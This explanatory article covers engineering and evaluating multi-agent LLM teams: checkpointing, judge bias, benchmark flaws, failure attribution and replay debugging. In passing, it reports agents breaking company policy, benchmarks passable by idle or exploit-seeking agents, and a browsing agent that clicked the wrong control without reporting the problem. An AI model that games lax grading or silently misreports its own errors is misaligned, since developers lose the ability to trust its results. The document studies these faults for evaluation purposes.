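An agent can fail even when the model's judgement is sound, because a website stops responding, a server restarts, or an engineer changes the software while the agent is using it. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that handling such faults was a large part of the work of turning its Research feature from a prototype into a product.

The worst response is to start again from the beginning. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a crash and every crash sends the agent back to the first step, the average number of steps it needs to complete *n* in a row is

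(1 − 0.99ⁿ) / (0.01 × 0.99ⁿ)

This comes to 173 for 100 steps and about 15,000 for 500 steps. If the software saves the agent's state after every step and resumes from there, the averages are 101 and 505. Anthropic built its system to save regular checkpoints and resume from where the error occurred, because restarts are expensive and frustrate users. Checkpoints only help with failures that a person or program detects. If the agent misreads yen as dollars and the error goes undetected, the software saves the wrong figure and later restores it.

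The system also retries failed operations automatically. This works well when the fault is temporary. If a tool fails at random 5 per cent of the time, three attempts will all fail about once in 8,000 cases. Retrying doesn't help when a page no longer exists, and it can do harm when the agent is changing something. If an order went through but the confirmation was lost, a second attempt places a second order. Anthropic found that telling the agent a tool was failing, and letting it find another way, worked surprisingly well.

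Updates can disrupt agents, which run almost continuously and may be at any stage of a task when a new version is ready. If the new version renames a search tool, for example, an agent halfway through its work may have a saved plan that uses the old name. To avoid such disruption, Anthropic uses rainbow deployment, which keeps both versions running while gradually moving traffic to the new one. Gradual release should also limit the damage from a bad update, which matters because a small change to the lead agent's prompt can unexpectedly alter the subagents' behaviour.

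Because the lead agent waited for every subagent in a round to finish, one slow search could delay the whole team. The probabilities multiply as they do for errors, so if each of ten independent subagents has a 90 per cent chance of finishing within five minutes, the chance that all ten do is only 35 per cent.

Alternatively, the lead agent can act on each result as it arrives and start new subagents while others are still searching. Anthropic expected this to become worthwhile as models took on longer tasks, but warned that keeping the agents' information consistent and stopping errors from spreading would be harder. A subagent could start working from a revenue figure that another subagent is about to correct.

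## How can the work of a team be judged?

A lead agent that acts on results as they arrive should finish sooner, but its developer also has to find out whether the team's reports have become better or worse. Ordinary software tests check that a given input leads through known steps to a known output, but an open-ended task has no fixed list of steps.

Suppose a test for a market survey lists five searches that a good agent should make. There are 5! = 120 possible orders, so a test that requires one of them rejects 119 equally good runs. Ignoring the order helps, but the test still fails an agent that finds all five facts in a single industry report. Anthropic advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's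 policy that gave the customer a better solution than the designers had planned, but the test counted this as a failure.

### Four things an evaluator can grade

An evaluator can grade what the team produced, the final state of the system it worked on, a few intermediate steps, or everything the team did.

| What the evaluator grades | Example | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | A market survey's claims, sources and coverage | A right answer reached by luck, and wasted work |
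| Final state | The database shows that the customer got a refund | A refund paid without checking who the customer was |
| Checkpoints | The team identified the customer, found the order and paid the refund | Mistakes between checkpoints, and valid routes that skip one |
| Process | Every message and tool call obeyed the company's rules | Whether the job got done, and whether a broken rule did any harm |

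When agents change a database or a program over many turns, Anthropic had success grading the final state, and it suggests adding checkpoints for complicated jobs. Checkpoints also allow partial credit, so an agent that identifies the customer but fails to pay the refund scores higher than one that fails immediately. Partial credit can make a team look more successful than it is, so *MAC-Bench* (2026), a test of teams on business and programming tasks, reports the average share of goals achieved separately from the share of tasks fully resolved. A team that meets four of five goals on every task achieves 80 per cent of its goals but fully resolves none of its tasks.

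Grading only the final state can hide serious faults. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined results on τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, and a program checks the database at the end. They had GPT-5 judge every run on six further requirements, such as obeying company policy, describing that policy accurately and doing what the agent had told the customer it would do. Depending on the model, between 27 and 78 per cent of successful runs broke at least one requirement. On the shop tasks, this changed the ranking:

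| Model | Right final state | Right final state and all six requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

The results in the right-hand column depend on the judge, GPT-5. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that it had flagged and confirmed about 94 to 95 per cent of them. But reading flagged runs can't reveal violations that the judge missed. GPT-5 was also one of the three models being graded.

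Process grading can also make agents look worse than they are. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports procedural violations in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. One common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. This breaks the test's protocol, but the customer may never notice. An evaluator therefore has to decide which rules matter. A skipped identity check should probably fail a run whatever the outcome, but an unusual order of searches shouldn't.

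### How Anthropic tested its Research team

Anthropic began testing its Research feature with about 20 queries that represented real use. An LLM judge gave each report scores from 0 to 1 on five criteria, along with an overall pass or fail. In a market survey, the criteria would catch faults like these:

| Criterion | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The report gives a company's revenue in dollars when the source gives it in yen |
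| Citation accuracy | The revenue is right, but the cited page doesn't mention it |
| Completeness | The user asked about Europe and Asia, and the report covers only Europe |
| Source quality | The revenue comes from a blog that copied it, although the annual report is online |
| Tool efficiency | The team made 50 searches to find the year a company was founded |

Of the judge's criteria, only tool efficiency concerns the process. Anthropic tried using several judges for the different components, but a single call with one prompt gave the most consistent scores and the closest match to human judgement. The judge was especially effective when a question had a clear answer, such as which three drug companies had the largest research budgets. Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends the opposite, a separate judge for each dimension. Neither publication gives figures, so a developer would have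 to test both approaches against human grades.

Human testers noticed that the early agents consistently chose content farms, websites that mass-produce pages to rank highly in search engines, over more authoritative sources lower in the results, such as academic papers and personal blogs. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped. Anthropic doesn't report how the judge had scored the reports that cited content farms. A person who reads many reports may be more likely to notice such a habit, because in any one report, citing a content farm looks like an isolated mistake.

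### What twenty queries can show

When a team's success rate on *n* independent tasks is *p*, the 95 per cent interval extends on either side by about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 20 tasks and a success rate of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/20), or 0.22. A team that passes 10 of 20 tasks could therefore have a true success rate between about 28 and 72 per cent.

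Testing on about 20 queries was precise enough for Anthropic at first, because early changes tend to have large effects. A change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30 to 80 per cent. If each version were tested on a separate set of 20 queries, that gain would be 50 points, give or take 27. A gain from 50 to 60 per cent would be 10 points, give or take 31, so the new version might well be worse. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many tasks. A measured success rate of 50 per cent is uncertain by about 10 points either way with 100 tasks, and by about 5 with 400.

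Giving both versions the same queries helps, because the comparison then depends only on the queries where their results differ. Suppose the results differ on six queries, and the new version passes all six. If the versions were equally good, all six differences would favor the same version only about one time in 32.

Published comparisons often rest on few tasks too. *MAC-Bench* has 48 test tasks in six categories, and each system attempted each task once. With eight tasks in a category, a score of 50 per cent is uncertain by roughly 35 points either way. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that Kim and colleagues used 20 tasks per comparison to check their rule for when teams beat single agents, which left intervals of about 20 points.

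Repeating the same tasks reduces a different kind of uncertainty, which comes from the agent's own variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software bugs. Scores from a single run per bug varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, so a reported gain of two or three points may be noise. But ten runs of 20 queries aren't equivalent to one run of 200 different queries. If a team always passes the same ten of the 20 and always fails the rest, it scores 50 per cent on every run, and its developer still doesn't know how it would do on other queries.

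### How well LLM judges agree with experts

An LLM judge makes hundreds of tests affordable, but its grades are useful only if they resemble those of experts. Most earlier studies checked this resemblance on texts of a few hundred tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews. In most of the tests, a judge compared two texts and was counted as right if it preferred the one the experts preferred, so guessing would be right about half the time.

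The judges included GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across 32 combinations of model and instructions, the average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, and the best combination reached 67.4. On research reports in their original format, with tables and figures, the average was 44.6 per cent. Guessing might score no better, because judges also had to recognise when the experts had rated two reports equally. Giving judges explicit criteria raised accuracy from 41.8 to 47.9 per cent on reports in their original format, and from 54.8 to 70.8 on plain-text research reports.

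Length and polish misled some AI judges. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain, and the answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on the orientation. Experts scored it 5.87, while Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26. Order also affected judgments, and GPT-5.2 contradicted its earlier preference in 55.6 per cent of cases when Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two medical reviews.

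Stronger judges seem to do better, although the evidence comes from small samples. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several LLM judges scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59, and those of the smaller Qwen3.8-27B at 0.43. The correlation between the experts themselves was 0.57. Research ideas are much shorter than reports. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used reports written by automated research systems, but only ten pairs. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent between the experts.

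If experts agree with each other only 58 per cent of the time, a judge can't agree with them 95 per cent of the time. A study that reports such a high figure may have given people an easier task. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), annotators saw the judge's scores and reasoning, and called 97.5 per cent of the scores reasonable. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), experts ranked three reports themselves, and the judge produced exactly the same ranking in 61 per cent of cases. Guessing would match about 17 per cent of the time, since three reports have six possible rankings. Matching the experts' own ranking is harder than giving a score they would accept, because a person who would have given a report 6 may still find a well-argued 8 reasonable.

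A judge checked on one kind of text may also fail on another. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested judges on reports about humanitarian emergencies. One judge, Luna, agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.76 on reports by professionals and 0.47 on reports by language models. Developers should therefore check a judge on a team's own reports before using it to grade them.

### Judges that prefer their own family

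Many judges also favour text from related models. Measuring this is difficult, because a judge may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's answers to 194 prompts, although no model judged its own. The table gives the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, with ties counting as half:

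| | Qwen 2.5 | Yi 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| This family's answers, judged by its own family | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Other families' answers, same judge | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| This family's answers, judged by the other three families | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The fair comparison is between the top and bottom rows, which hold the answers constant. It gives both the Qwen and Yi families an advantage of 7.6 points. Across all four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing the top two rows instead makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge unbiased, because all the judges rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

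Familiarity may explain part of judges' bias towards text from their own model family. Judges could predict such text more easily, assigning each token about twice the probability on average. When Awuni and colleagues took this into account, the estimated bias shrank by 61 per cent. Hiding the writer's name would do little to reduce the effect of familiarity, and in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which had models judge medical answers, it removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. Not all models favour their own answers, though. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated a positive bias for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none for some older Claude models, and a negative one for Llama 3 8B.

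This bias matters most when developers compare models from different companies. If a team and a single agent both run on Claude, a Claude judge may favour both about equally, so the comparison can still be fair. Shared errors are a bigger problem, because a judge built on the same model will probably accept false claims from both, and both scores will be too high. As with reviewers inside a team, a judge that opens the cited sources protects against this better than a larger panel of judges.

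### Did the members cooperate?

Even an accurate grade for the result doesn't measure how well the members worked together. A team can succeed because one agent does everything, even if the others get in its way, and a team that divides its work sensibly can still fail because the model can't do one essential step.

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure cooperation separately with *AgentWorld*, an online role-playing game with 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents. The agents have different skills and start in different places. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into weapons. Each agent takes one action per round, sees only its own surroundings and learns the rest from chat messages. A program checks whether the team has reached its goal within 25 to 55 rounds.

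| Model | Tasks completed | Average share of goals met | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 71.5% | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 62.7% | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 62.6% | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 43.5% | 7.5 |

These were small or older models by September 2026, so 52 per cent wasn't the limit of what agents could do then. Counting messages doesn't measure cooperation, since GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many as Gemini but completed fewer tasks. Many messages were useless, such as when one Gemini agent asked whether a wizard had received its sticks after the wizard had already made a staff from them.

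Shu and colleagues measure the share of a team's actions that contributed to its success:

CCE = number of contributing actions / number of all actions

CCE stands for causal collaboration effectiveness. An LLM judge first identifies the actions that directly achieved the goal. It then goes back through the rounds, marking every action that enabled one already marked. Suppose three agents have to make a magic staff, and two logs provide enough sticks:

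| Round | Lumberjack | Woodworker | Wizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cuts two logs ✓ | Waits | Greets the others |
| 2 | Gives the logs to the woodworker ✓ | Waits | Fights a rat |
| 3 | Cuts another log | Makes sticks ✓ | Waits |
| 4 | Cuts another log | Gives the sticks to the wizard ✓ | Waits |
| 5 | Cuts another log | Waits | Makes the staff ✓ |

The wizard could make the staff because the woodworker had handed over the sticks, and this chain of actions goes back to the first two logs. Five of the 15 actions contributed, so CCE is 33 per cent. In a similar task from AgentWorld, 12 of 27 actions contributed, or 44 per cent.

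Now suppose the wizard has every skill and takes all five steps alone while the other two agents wait. CCE is again 5/15, although nobody cooperated. Doing the same calculation for each agent distinguishes the two cases. In the team above, the lumberjack and the woodworker each score 40 per cent and the wizard scores 20, whereas the lone wizard scores 100 per cent and the others zero. AgentWorld avoids this problem because no agent has all the skills a task needs, but a developer who uses CCE elsewhere needs the individual scores too. CCE also penalises necessary waiting, such as the woodworker's wait for the logs.

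Gemini's average CCE was 0.320, from which Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of its agents' actions contributed. That overstates the waste, because they set CCE to zero for every failed task, however useful the early steps were. Gemini's teams completed 52% of their tasks and averaged 0.609 on those, which gives about 0.32 overall, so the overall figure largely reflects the success rate. On completed tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher, at 0.653. The underlying labels seem fairly sound, since a human annotator agreed with the judge on 69 of 84 actions and three judges ranked the four models in the same order.

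Turning off messages between agents gives more direct evidence of cooperation. Without messages, teams of Gemini agents completed 22.9 per cent of tasks, while a single agent with every role and item completed 28.6 per cent. The teams' advantage over a single agent therefore depended on exchanging messages.

### Faults in the tests themselves

Some tests give credit to agents that do nothing. τ-bench includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that ignores the customer also passes these tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent.

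This fault could easily distort a comparison of teams. In the larger teams that Paliskara and colleagues tested, many agents never acted, and τ-bench would count some of that idleness as success. Running an idle agent first or requiring a proper refusal in the reply would expose the problem. In a similar baseline for AgentWorld, agents that act at random complete 5.7 per cent of tasks.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that seven had tasks an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it, and seven had grading that didn't reliably detect success. On one of them, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100 per cent without completing any task. Bad grading can also understate ability. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, partly because "96.12" was marked wrong when the listed answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults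 and gave the model less restrictive software to work in, it scored 95 per cent.

A simulated customer adds another source of error, because it controls when the agent learns each fact. *UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that a simulated user may give away information too soon, invent facts or end the conversation early, any of which changes the task without changing how the test scores it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may be a clearer customer, or it may have seen the test's tasks during training.

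Seshadri and colleagues also had real people play the customer on 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's success with simulated customers averaged 50 per cent. With participants in the United States, it averaged 45.2 per cent. The averages are close because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of real ones, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time, it succeeded with 39.0 per cent. Some of this change would probably appear even if the same simulator were used again, because the agent can fail a task five times out of five by chance. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6 per cent) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4 per cent).

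The choice of simulator can decide whether a team appears to beat a single agent. Yang and Shi compared the two on τ²-bench with GPT-5.2 playing the customer, and in one comparison the team and the single agent tied. When GPT-4.1, the benchmark's default simulator, played the customer for the same agents and tasks, the team scored 10 points higher than the single agent.

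## How is a failure traced to one agent and one step?

A developer who knows that a team's report is wrong still has to find out what to repair. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused the failure. This can be difficult even when the important part of the trace is as short as in this market survey:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Researcher | Reads that a company's revenue is 30 billion yen and reports it as 30 billion dollars |
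| 9 | Analyst | Uses the figure to rank the company first in its market |
| 12 | Checker | Approves the report without opening the source |

At 150 yen to the dollar, the company's revenue is only $200 million. Correcting any of the three steps would have saved the report.

### Who is to blame?

The most widely used definition comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Let τ be the trace of a run, and let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace what agent *i* did at step *t* with a correct action, keep the earlier steps, and adjust the later ones to follow correctly from the change. If τ(*i*, *t*) is the resulting run, the original mistake is a decisive error when

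*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ(*i*, *t*)) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. All three steps in the example contain decisive errors, so the failure is traced to the researcher at step 4. The obvious fix is to require a currency with every figure.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. The report could still be corrected after step 4, because a later agent had the job of catching such mistakes. The failure is therefore traced to the checker at step 12, and the fix is to make it open the sources. Taken literally, "inevitable" means that every possible continuation of the run would fail. That would rarely be true before the last step, because a language model's output is partly random, so in practice the annotators have to consider which agent was responsible for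 checking. This approach fits the inference by Pitre and colleagues that success depends more on correcting mistakes than on avoiding them.

The designer may be more to blame than any agent, for example if the checker had no tool for opening web pages and so could not have acted correctly. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* argues that many failures come from design, partly because reorganising ChatDev raised its success rate without a change of model. In another of the paper's examples, a user asked ChatDev for a word game that picked a random word each day without a fixed word bank, but the agents wrote one with a fixed list. A better model might have followed that instruction, so the example doesn't show whether the design or the model was at fault.

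The choice of definition also affects test scores. A method that named the checker would be wrong under the definition of Zhang, Yin and colleagues but right under that of Chen, Wang and colleagues.

### Reading the trace whole, step by step or by halves

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 teams. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, each for a single question, and each contributed one failure with a trace of at most ten steps. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and their traces have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or 27 minutes on each, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

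The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the decisive error in three ways. It read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the trace that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of team, with and without access to the right answer to the original question:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step |
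|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole trace helps to identify the agent responsible, because the consequences of a mistake often appear later. All three methods were barely better than guessing at finding the exact step, and on the longest traces their accuracy was close to zero.

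Mistakes in long traces may be hard to locate because errors in judging the steps compound. If a reader checks steps in order, stops at its first objection and wrongly objects to 5 per cent of harmless steps, it has only an 8 per cent chance of reaching a mistake at step 50. Narrowing a trace of 128 steps to a single step by repeated halving takes seven decisions, and if each is right 80 per cent of the time, all seven are right 21 per cent of the time.

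Unreliable diagnoses of single runs can still be useful when combined across many runs. All three methods correctly found that Magentic-One's web-browsing agent was responsible for the most failures, so a developer would have known which agent to work on first.

### The best methods of 2026

Newer methods select more carefully what the model reads. The method in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, following handovers between agents and distinctive numbers, names or phrases that recur. In the example, "30 billion" would appear in the researcher's message, the analyst's ranking and the report, so a program can link those steps by matching the text. The program replaces repeated passages with references and adds a brief outline of the whole run. A model then identifies the agent and step in a single call.

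*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. Half the decisive errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end. The paper's method, RCTA, has a model summarise the trace in segments and propose suspicious steps. RCTA then retrieves the original text of those steps, along with the instructions the agents received. For instance, if the lead agent had told the researcher that the page gave its figures in dollars, that instruction would be the cause.

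| Dataset | Method | Model doing the diagnosis | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Who&When | CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA | CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| LongRCA | RCTA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA, 200 traces | RCTA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| LongRCA, 200 traces | RCTA | Kimi K3 | 61.5% | 31.5% |

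With the same method and model, accuracy at naming the step was half as high on LongRCA as on Who&When. Length is probably only part of the reason, because the tasks differ and Luo and colleagues supplied the right answers for Who&When but not for LongRCA. Other methods lost even more accuracy. *FALAT* (2026) reports step accuracies of 46.0 and 29.1 per cent on the two parts of Who&When, but its method reached 2.8 per cent when Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran it on LongRCA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

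A better model alone isn't enough to find the step that caused a failure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 2 of the 58 Magentic-One failures when it read whole traces, and in 19 when it used CoLFA. However, the failures are older than the models diagnosing them. The agents in the 126 algorithm-built teams ran on GPT-4o, and stronger agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

The figures for naming the agent at fault overstate how well methods identify it. On LongRCA, always choosing the agent most often at fault in each of the five task sources would be right 40.3 per cent of the time, only 11 percentage points below RCTA. Guessing from a step's position can also inflate step accuracy, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports only the gain over that guess.

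Some apparent errors in tracing failures are reasonable disagreements. When two people independently labelled the same LongRCA trace, they chose the same step 40.3 per cent of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 per cent of cases. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When failures and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. GPT-5 matched 53 per cent of the clear labels and 7 per cent of the uncertain ones. A label that names only one agent can also omit another agent's mistake. In one failure, Magentic-One's orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.

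Researchers can get more reliable labels by causing failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failures. Its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. They therefore know where each error began, but the traces average only 7.5 steps, and inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

### Long traces and ambiguous symptoms

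The traces that the Berkeley researchers first studied averaged more than 15,000 lines. At two seconds a line, reading one would take over eight hours. The reader still may not find the cause of the failure, because many logs record what each agent wrote but not the input it had at the time.

Suppose the analyst treats the revenue as dollars, and the log contains only its ranking. The missing currency has at least three possible explanations, which a developer can tell apart only with the agents' inputs:

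| Cause | Evidence in a full trace | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The researcher's source says yen, but its message doesn't | Require a currency in the message |
| Ignored | The word "yen" is in the analyst's input when it writes the ranking | Make the analyst convert every figure first |
| Forgotten | An earlier message says yen, but the software has since cut it from the analyst's context | Store figures and their units outside the context window |

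Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When from its logs, which contain only outputs. They collected 220 failures with complete inputs and details of each agent's configuration. When they removed this information, one method's accuracy fell from 30 to 17 per cent at identifying the step and from 66 to 54 per cent at identifying the agent.

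Running the team again may not reproduce the failure, because agents make different choices even with identical prompts. Anthropic had this difficulty when users complained that its Research agents were "not finding obvious information". It couldn't tell from the complaints whether the agents had written bad queries, chosen poor sources or run into tool failures.

### Replaying a run from an edited step

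A diagnosis based only on reading the log is an untested claim about what would have happened if the suspected step had been correct. To test it, a developer can return the team to that step, correct it and let the agents continue. In the example, this means keeping steps 1 to 3, changing step 4 to "30 billion yen" and running the rest again. The tool in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) lets people do this by hand.

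Ma and colleagues automated the procedure. Their software splits a run into attempts wherever the agents made a new plan, and a model proposes a faulty step in each. The software then rewrites the plan or an instruction to a subagent and continues the run from there. This turned 18 per cent of failed attempts into successes on one set of research questions and 28 per cent on another. It confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 per cent of the proposed causes. Many of the others were left unresolved, because a replay that fails again is evidence against a proposed cause only if the agents followed the edited instruction.

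A successful replay also doesn't identify a single error as the cause. Ma and colleagues found that different edits could each repair the same failure, just as correcting any one of the researcher, the analyst or the checker would have prevented the failure in the market survey. Replays can show which errors were decisive, but the developer still needs a rule for choosing between them.

A replay also doesn't exactly match the original definition, which assumes that everything after the corrected step goes right. In a replay, the analyst might receive the figure in yen and then use the wrong exchange rate, so the report would fail again even though the researcher's error had been decisive.

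Randomness makes a single replay especially unreliable. Suppose the team, restarted from step 4 without any edit, gets the currency right 30 per cent of the time. A useless edit would then seem to repair the failure in three replays out of ten. If a good edit raises the success rate to 80 per cent, one replay in five will still fail and make the edit look useless. The developer therefore needs to estimate

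effect = *p*(success with the edit) − *p*(success without the edit)

by replaying both versions several times from the same point. With 8 successes in 10 edited replays and 3 in 10 unedited ones, the estimated effect is 50 percentage points, give or take 38. That is fairly good evidence that the edit helps, but it takes twenty replays to test one step. The software also has to restore the surroundings, such as open web pages and files, or a change in them could be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

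*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids replaying runs by having a model judge whether a correction would have made the run succeed. The method beat the previous best step accuracy on the two parts of Who&When by 3.45 and 4.40 points, but the model's judgement is still a prediction. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' test, actual replays raised step accuracy by about as much, from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent.

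### Tracing without reading conversations

Developers can't replay every failure in a widely used product, and users may not want anyone to read their requests. Anthropic added tracing to its Research feature to find out why agents failed. It also monitors the agents' decision patterns and the structure of their interactions more broadly, without looking at the contents of individual conversations. Anthropic says this helps it find root causes and unexpected behaviour.

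Anthropic doesn't list what it records, but such a log could include which agent started which, how many searches each one ran, which tools returned errors, and whether the checker opened any pages. If the log showed that the checker had approved 1,000 reports but opened a source for only 20, a developer could see the fault without reading the reports.

The same log wouldn't show that a researcher had confused yen with dollars. For the complaint about obvious information, it could show that a search tool was failing, but a badly worded query would look like any other search. To find the badly worded query, the developer would need a conversation that a user had agreed to share, or a test question that produced the same failure.

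## When does a team of agents do better than one agent?

Dividing a job among several agents makes it harder to coordinate, grade and debug, so a team is worth building only if it does better than one agent. The best-known evidence that a team can do better comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Research feature. In June 2025, it reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal research test.

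The 90.2 per cent figure is a relative gain, so a rise from 10 to 19 per cent would count as about the same improvement as a rise from 40 to 76 per cent. Anthropic didn't publish the two scores, but if they can't exceed 100 per cent, the single agent scored at most 52.6 per cent (100 / 1.902). The team did especially well on broad requests that split into independent searches, such as finding the board members of dozens of companies.

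### How much of the gain is extra spending?

In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about fifteen times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. These are averages over ordinary use, so the ratio on the research test may have been different.

Spending four times as much can produce a large gain without any teamwork. Suppose one agent finds the right answer in 40 per cent of independent attempts. The chance that at least one of four attempts is right is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent. If a program could recognise the right answer, making four attempts would more than double the agent's score. The gain is smaller in real research, because the same agent tends to repeat its mistakes and a right answer doesn't always look different from a wrong one. Even so, comparing a team with a single attempt that costs a quarter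 as much can't separate the effect of the team's organisation from the effect of its larger budget.

Anthropic also says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95 per cent. The 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of the 90.2 per cent gain came from tokens, because the two figures come from different tests. It is also a correlation. An agent that runs out of leads and gives up early uses few tokens and fails, but forcing it to continue wouldn't necessarily help.

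Switching to a better model can improve performance more than using more tokens. Anthropic found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than giving Sonnet 3.7 twice as many tokens.

A single agent can't always use the extra tokens, though, because its recall gets worse as its context window fills up. Four agents with windows of 200,000 tokens each can take in 800,000 between them. So whether one agent with the team's token budget could match the team depends partly on how well the model uses a long context.

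### Why a message can't contain more than its source

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect one agent to win when budgets are equal. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team's agents pass on. The agents write the messages from the context, so *M* = *g*(*C*). A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

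*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, suppose four companies are equally likely to be the largest in a market, and the documents settle which one it is. The documents contain 2 bits of information about the answer. A subagent reads them and reports only that the largest company is one of the two Japanese ones. Its message contains 1 bit, and a lead agent that sees nothing else will be right half the time.

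This holds because an agent with the full context could write the same message itself and then do whatever the team would have done with it. The best possible use of the context is therefore at least as good as the best possible use of the message.

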